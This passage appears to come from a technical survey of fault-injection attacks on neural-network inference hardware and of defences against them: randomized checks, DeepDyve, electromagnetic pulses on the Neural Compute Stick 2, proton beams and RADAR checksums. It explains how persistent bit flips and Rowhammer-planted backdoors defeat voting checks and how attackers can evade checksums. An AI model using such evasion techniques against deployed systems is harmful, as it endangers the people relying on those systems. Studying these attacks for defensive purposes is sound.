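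Nevertheless, no fault succeeded when Hommes and colleagues aimed 500 electromagnetic pulses at the copy, one per trial and always with the same timing. The alarm went off in 107 trials (21.4%). If the trials were independent, the true success rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to a single pulse with this timing. The design assumes that a fault affects at most one of the two randomized instances.

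The second operation was smlad, a processor instruction that does much of the work in 8-bit convolutions. It treats each 32-bit register as two 16-bit numbers, multiplies two pairs of them and adds both products to a running sum. With inputs a, weights b and a running sum c, the reduction is

smlad(a, b, c) = smlad(a + r, b, c) − smlad(r, b, 0)

The running sum goes into only one of the two calls, so it does not cancel. The program evaluates the right-hand side twice, with different random numbers, and compares the results. This design also assumes that at most one instance is faulty. Hommes and colleagues studied it in simulation and reported no trials with pulses.

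The published code can raise false alarms because it computes a + r with an ordinary 32-bit addition, which lets a carry from the lower 16 bits spill into the upper 16. Suppose the inputs are −5 in the lower half and 7 in the upper half, with weights of 2 and 3 and a running sum of 0. The correct result is −10 + 21 = 11. If r adds 2 to the lower half, there is no carry and the result is 11. If r adds 10, the carry turns the 7 into an 8 and the result is 14, so the program would report a fault although none had occurred. The Cortex-M4's SADD16 instruction would prevent this by adding the two halves separately, provided that r is small enough for each sum to fit in 16 bits.

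One instruction becomes ten, and the number of registers rises from four to eight. These counts don't include generating two random numbers for every multiply-accumulate. Optimized convolution code already uses all the available registers, so the program would have to move more values to and from memory. Hommes and colleagues expect the whole model to slow down almost as much as this one instruction, by a factor of about ten.

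Protecting a whole layer at once should take less computation. Four of the ten instructions are multiply-accumulates, which matches the fourfold computation needed to compare two randomized runs of a layer. The other six add, subtract, compare and branch, and a layer-wide version needs those steps only once per input or output. But it also needs working memory for the random numbers and the extra sums. For the layer with 256 inputs, storing r and x + r as 16-bit numbers would take 1 KB.

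## One corrupted weight worked through: why every randomized run agrees

A protected layer multiplies its weights by several randomized inputs, but it reads those weights from the same memory every time. A layer with four weights is enough to show what happens when one of them has changed.

The layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its weights are W = [[3, −2], [1, 4]], where each inner pair is one row, and its input is x = (5, 7). The first output is 3·5 − 2·7 = 1 and the second is 1·5 + 4·7 = 33, so Wx = (1, 33).

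Suppose the top bit of the stored 3 flips, which turns it into −125. The matrix in memory is now W′ = [[−125, −2], [1, 4]]. An unprotected layer computes −125·5 − 2·7 = −639 for its first output, while the second is still 33. A protected layer picks a random r and computes W′(x + r) − W′r instead. Two choices of r give these results:

| r | x + r | W′(x + r) | W′r | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
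| (2, 9) | (7, 16) | (−907, 71) | (−268, 38) | (−639, 33) |
| (4, −3) | (9, 4) | (−1133, 25) | (−494, −8) | (−639, 33) |

The intermediate values all differ, but both runs return (−639, 33), the same wrong answer as the unprotected layer. Comparing the runs therefore detects no error. Erata and colleagues suggest that a program should at least log an error when its votes differ, but here the vote is unanimous, so the program would log nothing.

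The harm depends on what comes next in the network. ReLU would turn −639 into 0, which is close to the correct value of 1. But if the first weight had been −3, the same flip would have made it 125. The first output would then have been 611 instead of −29, and ReLU would have passed on 611 instead of 0.

### Why the random numbers cancel

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, whatever numbers the matrix contains. For any r,

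W′(x + r) − W′r = W′x + W′r − W′r = W′x

The proof never uses the original weights, so it holds for both intact and corrupted weights. It also holds for every r, so drawing more or better random numbers cannot change the result.

The individual calls have different errors. Let W′ = W + E, where E has −128 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With r = (2, 9), the first output of W′(x + r) is off by −128·7 = −896 and that of W′r by −128·2 = −256. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels the part of the error that depends on r and leaves an error of −640, or −128·5.

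In general, if a weight changes by d, the output it feeds changes by d times the input that the weight multiplies. The corrupted layer is therefore right only when that input is 0, which is one of the 256 values an 8-bit input can take. But a self-corrector needs a program that is right on most inputs.

The same reasoning applies to any identity that the corrupted function also satisfies. Suppose a bad weight in an earlier layer changes a sigmoid's input from 2 to −3. The randomized sigmoid will then correctly compute σ(−3), about 0.05, on every run, whereas the uncorrupted network would have computed σ(2), about 0.88.

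This problem also occurs in equation solvers. *Fault-tolerant linear solvers via selective reliability* (2012) points out that many iterative methods, which improve an approximate solution step by step, tolerate occasional transient faults. But if entries of the matrix stay wrong throughout, the method solves the wrong system. Suppose a solver has to find the x for which Wx = (1, 33), where the correct answer is (5, 7). With W′ in memory, it converges to about (−0.14, 8.29), and that answer passes if the solver checks it against W′.

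The randomized runs contain no information about what the weight used to be. A record made before the change, such as a stored sum of each column, would expose the error.

### Splitting the weights into random shares

The reduction that Erata and colleagues list for matrix products also splits the weights into two random shares, whose values change on every run. This might seem to solve the problem.

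Splitting the weights into random shares does not remove the error, because the program has to make the shares from the corrupted weights in memory, W′. If it draws a random matrix S, the other share is W′ − S, and the two add up to W′. For example, with S = [[10, 3], [−6, 1]], the other share is [[−135, −5], [7, 3]]. Multiplying each share by x gives (71, −23) and (−710, 56), which add up to W′x = (−639, 33). Splitting the input as well changes nothing, since the products still add up to W′x.

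Even if a developer split W on a trusted computer and stored only the shares on the device, a bit flip could still corrupt the weight. If 8-bit shares are added modulo 256, flipping the top bit of either share of the 3 again changes the sum to −125. Storing shares also doubles the number of bits that a particle or an attacker could hit. Comparing the results from two different stored splits of W would reveal the flip, but so would comparing the results from two plain copies, which need half the memory.

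The protected multiply-accumulate built by Hommes and colleagues has this weakness too. All four of its multiplications take the weights from the same register. In the earlier example, the inputs −5 and 7 and the weights 2 and 3 gave 11. If the stored 2 has become −126 and the random numbers cause no carry, both randomized instances return 630 + 21 = 651 and the comparison passes. If the register changes between the two instances, their results differ and the alarm goes off.

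An attacker using brief faults needs two of them to get past this routine's check, either to give both instances the same wrong result or to corrupt one instance and then the comparison. In simulation, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to defeat the protected multiply-accumulate. For their protected copy routine, two pulses would have to arrive within 400 nanoseconds. Their pulse generator needed at least 800 nanoseconds to recover its strength, although they note that another model can fire again after 10 nanoseconds. An attacker who corrupts the weight before the first instance begins needs only one fault, so there is no second one to time.

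### A floor under the error

Let q be the probability that, when an inference begins, the shared state is already corrupted in a way that changes the answer. If it is, all the runs return the same wrong answer, and so does the vote. A second fault could undo the error in one run by chance, but this would have to happen in most of the runs to change the outcome, which is too unlikely to matter.

The state is good with probability 1 − q. In that case the vote can still fail because of brief faults, with a probability v that shrinks as the number of runs grows. The total probability of a wrong answer is

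q + (1 − q)v

More runs can bring v as close to zero as the designer likes, but they cannot bring the total below q.

Suppose that brief faults spoil each run with probability 0.02, as in the earlier calculation for the 2024 defence. The next table compares the risk from independent faults alone with the total risk for q = 0.01. A vote counts as failed unless more than half of the runs give the right answer.

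| Runs | Independent faults only | Total with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0298 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0112 |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.0100 |

Going from one run to three removes almost all the error that voting can remove. Using ten runs instead of three more than triples the work but lowers the total error only from 1.12% to 1.00%. Halving q would help much more, which requires keeping bad values out of memory or replacing them sooner.

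The value of 0.01 is only an illustration. The real figure depends on the device, its surroundings and how often a wrong value changes the answer. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. The researchers simulated a small program that learns to cross a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes, and replaced one of its weights at a time with a wrong value. Of 91 wrong but finite values, 68 left the program on a shortest path. In a version where every weight affected many squares of the grid, only 35 of 91 did. The two versions also used different maps and learning rates, so the difference in weight sharing may not fully explain the gap. If a quarter of corruptions change the answer, as in the first version, a device would have to be corrupted 4% of the time to reach q = 0.01.

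An average such as q also doesn't show how errors are distributed. A q of 0.01 could come from independent faults spread over all the devices in a fleet, or from a bad weight in ten devices out of a thousand. In the second case, the other 990 devices would work properly, but those ten would repeat their errors until someone reloaded the weights, and taking more votes on them would not help.

### A lasting fault that voting can repair

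Randomized self-reduction can still handle a lasting fault that leaves most inputs unaffected, such as the Pentium's missing table entries. Suppose a program P computes f(x) = 3x modulo 256 by looking up the answer in a 256-entry table. The top bit of entry 5 flips, changing it from 15 to 143.

The randomized program computes P(5 + r) − P(r), with all arithmetic modulo 256. For r = 2, it looks up entries 7 and 2 and gets 21 − 6 = 15. For r = 100, it looks up entries 105 and 100 and gets 59 − 44 = 15. It reads the bad entry only if r is 0 or 5.

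For any input x, if entry k is wrong, a run can fail only when x + r = k or r = k, so at most two of the 256 values of r can cause a failure. When x = 0, none can, because the program subtracts the same entry from itself.

A run therefore fails with probability at most 2/256, or about 0.8%. If the program draws a fresh r for each run, the majority of three runs is wrong less than once in 5,000 inferences, and the majority of five less than once in 200,000. These figures don't depend on how long the entry has been wrong.

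More damage weakens the protection gradually. With m wrong entries, at most 2m values of r can make a run fail. If 32 of the table's 256 entries are wrong, a run fails at most a quarter of the time, and a vote over enough runs still gives the right answer. Once 64 entries are wrong, up to half the runs may fail, so the vote is no longer guaranteed to work.

The table stores a separate answer for each input, whereas a layer uses each weight for almost every input. So a bad table entry spoils one query in 256, while a bad 8-bit weight spoils up to 255 in 256. Both errors may last for years, but only the table error leaves enough correct answers for the vote to work.

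### A wrong address, a stuck generator and a bad vote

A designer can judge other kinds of damage by checking how many randomized queries they affect and whether the resulting errors remain after the program combines the answers.

Suppose a register contains the address of the first weight, and the matrix W is stored row by row as 3, −2, 1, 4. If the address is one byte too high, the program skips the 3 and reads whatever follows the 4. If that is a 6, the layer uses the matrix [[−2, 1], [4, 6]] and returns (−3, 62) for x = (5, 7), whatever r is. Every stored weight is correct, but the wrong address affects every query, so the vote cannot correct the error. If the program reloads the address before each call, a brief fault in the register spoils only one run.

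The protected copy by Hommes and colleagues would miss address errors of this kind. Both of its randomized instances read the source through the same address register, so they would load the same wrong byte. The final check reads the destination through the same register the program used to write it. If that address is wrong, the program writes to the wrong place, reads the expected byte back from there and reports no fault.

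Occasionally an address error affects almost every query but does no harm, so counting the affected queries isn't always enough to tell whether the final answer is wrong. If the program with the lookup table starts one entry too late, it returns 3(y + 1) instead of 3y for almost every query y. Each of these answers is too high by 3, so the subtraction removes the error. With r = 2, for instance, the program computes 24 − 9 = 15, the right answer for x = 5. It can go wrong only when one of its queries reads past the end of the table.

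A stuck random-number generator produces no wrong answers by itself, because W(x + r) − Wr equals Wx for every r as long as the weights are intact. But the device loses its protection against power measurements and its ability to correct for a bad table entry by voting across runs. If r is stuck at 2 and entry 5 is wrong, the program gives the right answer for x = 5 but fails every time for x = 3, because it always computes P(5) − P(2). If r is stuck at 5, it fails for every x except 0.

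Slooff and colleagues found voltage glitches that disturbed random-number generation on a microcontroller, so attacks on the generator are realistic. Erata and colleagues did not design their defence for such attacks, but they mention a simple check that compares two successive random numbers and treats a repeat as a fault. With 32-bit numbers, a working generator would almost never trigger the check. The check would miss a faulty generator that alternates between two values.

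A fault in the vote can make the final answer wrong even if every query was right. In the Boyer–Moore algorithm, the winning value is stored in a single variable. If a glitch changes this variable after the count, the output changes too, and no later step compares it with the votes. Erata and colleagues describe a protected vote that shuffles the list of answers, counts it several times and takes the majority of those counts. This helps against a brief fault during one count, but the result still depends on one last vote among the counts. If a lasting fault has altered the counting function's code, every count runs the altered code.

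### Three copies with one shared input

A majority vote among separate copies of the stored data can override a lasting error. Slooff and colleagues tested this on a real microcontroller. Their program used Q-learning to control a simulated traffic light. It kept a table estimating the long-term reward of each action in each situation, and updated an entry after every decision. The table had 512 entries, one for each combination of 256 traffic situations and two light phases.

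In the unprotected version, the researchers glitched the updates until one entry became infinite, and then stopped. The infinite value spread through later updates to about 20 entries. The vehicles' accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500 and did not recover during the 100-episode run.

The protected version stored three copies of the table. After each update, it took a majority vote on the entry it had just changed and wrote the winning value to all three. Of 200 glitched updates, 72 made the copies disagree, and the vote corrected all 72. The other 128 halted the device. An attacker could therefore still stop the controller, though a halted device is easier to notice than a wrong table.

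The three copies do not help when the same wrong value reaches all of them. In the version that crossed the grid, the program looked up the reward once and used it to update every copy. Glitches often changed this reward to about 2.123, although the only correct values were 0 and 1. Suppose the correct reward and the table entries involved are all 0. With that experiment's learning rate of 0.7, the program writes 0.7 × 2.123 ≈ 1.49 to all three copies, so they agree.

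Learning can reduce such an error, because each later update of the same entry keeps only 30% of its old value. The 1.49 contributes about 0.45 after one more update and 0.13 after two. A network with fixed weights cannot recover this way.

The researchers aimed their glitches only at the update, not at the voting step, which runs once. The 72 corrections therefore don't show how the design would handle a damaged vote.

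### DeepDyve and the limits of running again

Three copies of a large network take up a lot of memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, proposed a cheaper check that compares the network with a much smaller one. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. The original network and the small checker both classify the input.
2. If they choose the same class, the system accepts it.
3. If they disagree, the original network classifies the input again.
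4. The system accepts the second answer from the original network, whether or not the checker agrees with it.

The researchers train the checker to imitate the original network, including its mistakes, so that the two disagree as rarely as possible. With no faults, they agreed on 91.62% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original network had to run again on the other 8.38%, which accounts for most of the method's 9.18% overhead. The checker needed less than 1% of the original network's computation. A larger checker would disagree less often but take longer to run, so the researchers looked for the size with the lowest total overhead.

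Li and colleagues tested the method by simulating bit flips in 8-bit networks and counting how many of the resulting misclassifications the checker detected. On CIFAR-10, it detected about 76% of those caused by random flips and 98% of those caused by flips chosen to do the most damage. A check for activations outside their normal range detected 9% and 44%, respectively. The checker can detect a changed weight because it has its own weights, whereas randomized runs of a single network all use the same ones.

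Once the method detects a fault, recovery depends on the second run being free of it. Li and colleagues assumed that the same transient fault would not occur in consecutive runs, because accidental faults are rare and a Rowhammer attack takes several minutes to prepare. But a corrupted weight persists into the second run, so the attacker doesn't need to attack again.

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) object that bits flipped by Rowhammer stay in memory until the computer reloads the data from disk, so the repeated inference uses the same changed model. The checker may correctly raise the alarm, but the system then accepts the original network's wrong answer the second time.

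In their attack on a real computer, Tol and colleagues flipped 10 of the 2.2 million bits in an image classifier. The changed network still classified 89% of ordinary test images correctly, down from about 92%. When they added a certain pattern to an image, the network chose the class they wanted about 93% of the time. They based their objection on how DeepDyve works and did not report testing it against this attack, but their reasoning is sound, because a network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input unless something disturbs one of the runs.

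A sharp rise in the rate of disagreement between the network and the checker over many images would be better evidence of lasting damage than a single image on which the second answer also differs from the checker's. If DeepDyve raised a permanent alarm for every such image, a healthy network would trigger it on about one CIFAR-10 image in twelve, because the checker is less accurate. An attack that affects only images with a special pattern might not cause a sharp rise until someone used the pattern.

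*TrainSDC* (2026), a later study of silent errors in training large language models, states the limits of its fault model more openly. It counts a computation error as transient only if the next execution does not retain the corrupted value. It excludes lasting storage faults on the grounds that storage systems commonly have error-correcting codes and are easier to check. Relying on those codes is reasonable on a server that has them, but it does not protect a small device that lacks them.

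DeepDyve could answer the objection by reloading the weights from an uncorrupted copy before the second run. In the attack by Tol and colleagues, closing and reopening the weight file might not have been enough, because the operating system keeps recently used files in memory to save time. Rowhammer changes the bits without going through the operating system, so the system has no record of the change and supplies the corrupted copy again.

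## Electromagnetic pulses on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

The layer with one wrong weight was a worked example, and the objection to DeepDyve was theoretical. In May 2026, Kučerák and colleagues reported observing the same kind of failure on a commercial accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. One 160-nanosecond electromagnetic pulse could make the device give wrong answers until they reloaded the model.

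The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB stick that runs neural networks for a host computer such as a Raspberry Pi. The host prepares a network with OpenVINO, Intel's inference software, and loads it into the stick's memory. The network stays there while the host sends images and receives a score for each class. Intel took the last orders in February 2022 and ended technical support in June 2023, so the findings matter mainly for sticks already in use and as evidence about similar accelerators.

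In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues had already shown that pulses can cause errors on this device. They aimed bursts of 50 pulses at a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In 100 repetitions with settings known to cause faults, 47% of attempts had no effect, 32% caused a system error and 21% produced a wrong digit. They did not examine whether the errors carried over to later inputs.

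### One pulse per trial

Kučerák and colleagues tested three image classifiers: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 18 and 50 layers, and VGG-11, an 11-layer network with very large final layers. All three sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Each trial had five steps:

1. Load the model and classify a reference image to confirm that it loaded correctly.
2. Move a coil 1 mm wide to a chosen point just above the chip.
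3. Start classifying 512 images and deliver one pulse a second later, or deliver the pulse a second before starting.
4. Record the accuracy and whether the stick kept responding.
5. Reload the model for the next trial.

The reload prevents damage in one trial from carrying over to the next, as the board reset did in the 2024 experiments on cryptographic code. But each trial here covers hundreds of inferences instead of one output, which leaves time for lasting damage to show.

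The researchers first ran about 16,000 search trials. A program chose each position, height and voltage based on earlier results and favoured settings that changed the accuracy, so these trials do not give a fair estimate of how often faults occur. They revealed two sensitive areas about 7 mm apart. Pulses between the two areas mostly made the stick hang.

For the measured tests, the researchers picked a point that had produced many wrong answers and few hangs. They repeated the same pulse there 256 times for each network at each timing, for a total of 1,536 trials.

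### Four outcomes

Kučerák and colleagues sorted the trials by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is right. Without a pulse, accuracy was 72.1% for ResNet-18, 78.1% for ResNet-50 and 70.9% for VGG-11. They called a trial unchanged if accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of normal, minor if it differed by 1 to 50 points, and major degradation if it dropped by more than 50 points and stayed down until the next reload. In a device failure, the stick stopped giving valid results and the host had to cut its power.

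| Network | Pulse | Unchanged | Minor | Major | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

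Between 18% and 31% of the pulses caused major degradation, depending on the network and the timing. The researchers chose the position for its high error rate, so these figures apply to an attacker who has already mapped the chip, and a stray pulse would do damage far less often.

Kučerák and colleagues suggest that developers could improve reliability by choosing a more robust network. The table only weakly supports this, because VGG-11 had the lowest rate of major degradation when the pulse came during inference and the highest when it came before inference. The better choice therefore depends on when the pulse arrives. All the figures also come from a single stick, and another might respond differently.

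The "unchanged" column probably includes some errors. A momentary fault that spoils one image out of 512 changes the accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within the margin. Repeated runs and a vote could correct this sort of fault, but we can't tell from the table how common it is compared with lasting damage. Some of the lasting damage the researchers describe changed the labels of only one or two images, which would also fall within the margin.

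### Wrong answers until the next reload

In the trials with major degradation, top-1 accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there for the rest of the trial. The stick still accepted images and returned scores, and OpenVINO reported no error. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time, without a power cycle.

ResNet-50's accuracy after a pulse during inference was still 2% to 3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Kučerák and colleagues take this as a sign that some damaged networks kept part of their ability. It may also be because the stick had already been classifying images for a second when the pulse arrived. Thirteen correct answers in that second would be enough for 2.5%.

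The researchers recorded the full scores for 22 cases of major degradation in ResNet-50. In 12 of them, some scores reached ±1023.5, the limit of the stick's number format, and the network assigned every image to the same class. That class differed from case to case even though the pulse settings stayed the same. In the other 10, the scores looked normal, but the network predicted only about 350 different classes instead of about 640, and its most common class accounted for 8% of images instead of 0.4%. A simple range check on the host could detect the extreme scores but would miss these 10 cases.

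In those 10 cases, the damaged network agreed with the healthy one on about 23% of images. Since the healthy network is right on 78% of images, the damaged network should be right on roughly 18%, not 2% to 3%. The recordings include 640 classes, so they must have covered more than 512 images. They may therefore come from separate runs with somewhat milder damage.

### Pulses on an idle stick

In half of the 1,536 trials, the stick had a model in memory but was not processing an image when the pulse arrived. The pulse caused major degradation in 190 of these 768 trials, and in 188 of the 768 in which the stick was processing one. The model had passed its test with the reference image before the pulse. A device that checked its model only at load time would therefore have accepted it and then used the damaged version.

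The idle trials also help explain the minor errors. When no calculation is running, a pulse can affect later answers only by changing something the stick has stored. VGG-11 had 60 minor outcomes in these trials, more than with pulses during inference, while the two ResNets had none. Lasting damage can therefore be small enough to leave a network mostly working, which makes it harder to notice.

Few places on the chip were sensitive to the pulse while the chip was idle. The researchers moved the coil to 2,750 random points and delivered the pulse before inference, and three trials showed clear major degradation. An accidental disturbance is unlikely to hit a sensitive place, but an attacker with access to the stick can search for one and return to it.

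In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) also saw corruption persist across later runs of language models on edge hardware, so the effect is not limited to image classifiers.

### Where the damage might be

A corrupted weight would explain these results, but nobody has seen one on the stick. OpenVINO has no function for reading the loaded weights back, and Intel has published no debug interface for inspecting the chip's internal state. The damage lasted from image to image and disappeared after a reload, so Kučerák and colleagues deduce that it was in the loaded model or its settings.

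They consider whether the pulse changed the weights, the compiled instructions that arrive with them, or settings such as scales and buffer addresses that the stick prepares once and then reuses. A reload would probably replace all three, so the recovery does not show which of them the pulse changed.

OpenVINO's *MYRIAD Device* documentation lists an option, off by default, that resets every connected stick whenever the host loads a model. If the researchers left it off, reloading the model without a reset was enough to clear the corruption, which suggests that the corruption was not in firmware that only a restart would replace.

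Kučerák and colleagues plan to examine the results of individual layers, which might narrow the search. Bhasin and colleagues had already found some faults in which values in the first fully connected layer jumped from about −2 to more than 2,000. Such a jump shows where an error first appears, but a wrong weight, instruction or scale could cause it.

The researchers did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses, so they cannot completely rule out other causes, such as overheating or a USB problem. These causes are unlikely to explain the main result, because the failures clustered at particular points on the chip. In a separate test with another coil, the same pulse caused major degradation in 10 of 64 trials on each of two days.

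### Number formats on a memory chip

A few months earlier, the same three researchers had studied damage to stored weights directly in *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026). They wrote part of a network to a separate 4 MB SRAM chip, hit the chip with one pulse and read its contents back, so they knew exactly which bits had changed. They then put the damaged part back and ran the network on an ordinary graphics processor, but could not observe how a complete edge device would behave.

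They tested the three networks from the stick and ResNet-34, each in four number formats, and produced 352 damaged models. A pulse changed an average of 6.0% to 7.5% of the bits on the chip, depending on the format. That is at least two million bits, compared with the single flip in the earlier worked example.

The accuracy of networks with floating-point weights almost always fell to the level of random guessing. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent sets the power of two that multiplies the rest of the number. The weight 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, which stands for 2¹⁴⁻¹⁵ = 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the stored exponent and turns the weight into 2¹⁵ = 32,768. In the earlier 8-bit example, a flip could change a weight by at most 1.28.

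An exponent of all ones can also produce NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one such weight can spoil everything computed from it. About 1.3% of 32-bit weights and 0.1% of 16-bit weights became NaN after a pulse.

Integer weights held up better, but mainly in the later parts of the networks. The next table gives top-1 accuracy for some of the models, broken down by which part the researchers damaged.

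| Network and format | Undamaged | Early part | Middle part | Final part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |

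Damage to the early layers ruined every model in the table. VGG-11 survived damage to its middle part because one layer there has about 103 million weights. The researchers estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of those weights in the 8-bit version. The same 4 MB would hold about a third of ResNet-18, so the comparison between networks partly reflects their size.

The integers' advantage may also depend on how this chip failed. The pulses often changed bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. Breier and colleagues write that such a byte sets an integer weight to its maximum value. In two's complement, however, these bytes stand for −1 and −2, which are close to zero and fairly harmless. Flipping the top bit of each of the same weights would change each by 128 and might do much more damage.

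Developers cannot easily use this advantage on the stick, because Intel's *Should I choose FP16 or FP32 for my deep learning model* advises using 16-bit floating-point models there. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that VGG-11 had more minor outcomes on the stick because its wide final layers can absorb damage. The memory-chip results complicate this explanation, since the 16-bit version of VGG-11 lost almost all its accuracy when the damage hit its largest layer. The explanation could still be right if a pulse changes far fewer bits on the stick, but the number of bits it changes there is unknown.

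### A similar failure under a proton beam

Particles can produce the same pattern without an attacker. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) placed a different accelerator in a proton beam. The accelerator ran a small classifier on ten CIFAR-10 images in random order, and the system reloaded the model after every 100 inferences.

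In one of these blocks, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. The program kept running and returned the wrong answers at the normal rate, one every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed before the block began, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

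The scheduled reload ended the observation after about 0.9 seconds. At the same rate, a device that never reloaded its model could give about 150,000 wrong answers in an hour. Memon and colleagues could not tell whether the reload repaired the fault, because the next block did not finish. They count the 39 errors as one event because a single lasting fault probably caused them all.

The experiment recorded one other case of wrong answers, with three errors. It also recorded seven interruptions that stopped the program. The beam delivered about ten million protons per square centimetre per second, so these numbers do not indicate how often a device would fail in ordinary use. In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, Badat (2025) tested the Myriad X, the chip inside the Neural Compute Stick 2, in another proton beam and also found recurring errors.

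### A response for each outcome

Kučerák and colleagues recommend a different response to each type of failure. For a stick that stops responding, they suggest a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when an answer takes too long. The host then cuts the USB power, restores it and reloads the model. This worked after every device failure in their experiments.

A watchdog alone would miss most of the harm. Of the 800 trials in which the pulse had a measurable effect, 487 left the stick answering on time but with wrong results. The proton experiment had the same problem, since a watchdog would not have flagged 39 answers that arrived on time.

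For major degradation, the researchers recommend classifying a known reference image at intervals and reloading the model if the answer changes. The length of the interval limits how many wrong answers the stick can give before the host detects the degradation.

Minor errors are harder to detect, because a damaged network may still classify the reference image correctly. For these errors, Kučerák and colleagues recommend comparing or voting on the results of separate accelerators, each with its own copy of the model. They did not measure how many faults the reference images or the vote would detect.

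Repeated runs on one stick would share the damaged state, but randomized inputs might still reveal some of the damage if values in the network reach their upper limit. Suppose a damaged layer would return 3,000 for x + r and 2,500 for r, but the hardware caps both at 1,023.5. The difference is 0 instead of 500. With another r, the two values might be 900 and 400, a difference of 500, and the mismatch between the two results would trigger an alarm. But a program that subtracts the full sums before the hardware caps them, as it should to avoid rounding errors, would get 500 both times and miss the damage.

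## Checksums and parity codes on weights

A program can detect a changed weight by computing a checksum while the weights are still correct, saving it, and comparing it with one computed later. The simplest checksum is a sum. In the layer from the worked example, the weights 3, −2, 1 and 4 add up to 6. If the top bit of the 3 flips, the weight becomes −125 and the sum becomes −122, which doesn't match the saved 6. Flipping bit k of any weight changes the sum by 2ᵏ in one direction or the other, so a full sum detects any single flip.

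However, two flips can cancel in the sum. The weight −2 is 11111110 in binary, and flipping its top bit gives 126. If the 3 also becomes −125, the sum is still −125 + 126 + 1 + 4 = 6. But for the input x = (5, 7), the layer's first output changes from 1 to −625 + 882 = 257.

If one random bit flips in each of two weights, the flips are in the same bit position one time in eight, and in about half of those cases they change the sum in opposite directions and cancel out. The checksum therefore fails to detect about one such pair in 16, and an attacker can deliberately choose a pair that cancels. A sum also doesn't depend on the order of the weights, so swapping the 3 and the −2 would not change it.

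### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) adapts the sum to defend against an attack that searches for the bits whose change would harm the network most, then flips them with Rowhammer. Ten flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%. In 100 simulated attacks on this network, 913 of the 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight. In ResNet-20, a smaller network, all 1,000 did. Most of the targeted weights were close to zero, and flipping the top bit makes such weights large.

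RADAR therefore concentrates on the top bit. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a total M, and keeps only two bits of the result:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. For the four weights above, M is 6 and both bits are 0. After the 3 becomes −125, M is −122, both quotients round down to −1, and both bits become 1. A single top-bit flip changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, as they do in an ordinary sum.

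Two further steps make cancellation harder to arrange. The first, masking, uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer to determine whether the program adds or subtracts each weight. Suppose the program subtracts the −2 and adds the others. The clean total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10. After both flips it is −125 − 126 + 1 + 4 = −246, so S_A changes from 0 to 1 and the program detects the attack. An attacker who does not know the key can no longer choose a pair of flips that is sure to cancel, though any pair of top-bit flips in one group still has a 50% chance of cancelling.

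The second step is interleaving, which builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. With 128 weights and groups of 16, the first group might contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. Flips that cluster in one part of a layer then fall into different groups, so they cannot cancel each other out.

In the tests, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the 10 bit flips in ResNet-18. Without interleaving, it detected about 7 of 10 in ResNet-20 when the groups had 64 weights, and nearly all when the groups were very small. With groups of 512 weights, the signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 KB, and in simulation the interleaved check added 1.83% to the running time. The check only detects errors. RADAR then sets every weight in a suspicious group to zero.

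### Flips below the top bit

The two-bit signature is much less likely to detect flips in the lower bits. Flipping bit 6 of the 3 turns it into 67 and raises the total from 6 to 70, which is still between 0 and 128, so neither signature bit changes. If a group's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between two consecutive multiples of 128, the signature detects a flip in bit 6 half the time, in bit 5 a quarter of the time and in bit 0 once in 128.

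Tol and colleagues, who used Rowhammer to plant a hidden trigger in a network, object that an attacker could evade RADAR by not flipping the top bits. They estimate that protecting all eight bits would add about 40% to ResNet-20's running time. Li, Rakin and colleagues had already considered this attack and found that it took about 30 flips in bit 6 to do as much damage as ten flips in the top bit. They proposed a third signature bit to cover bit 6.

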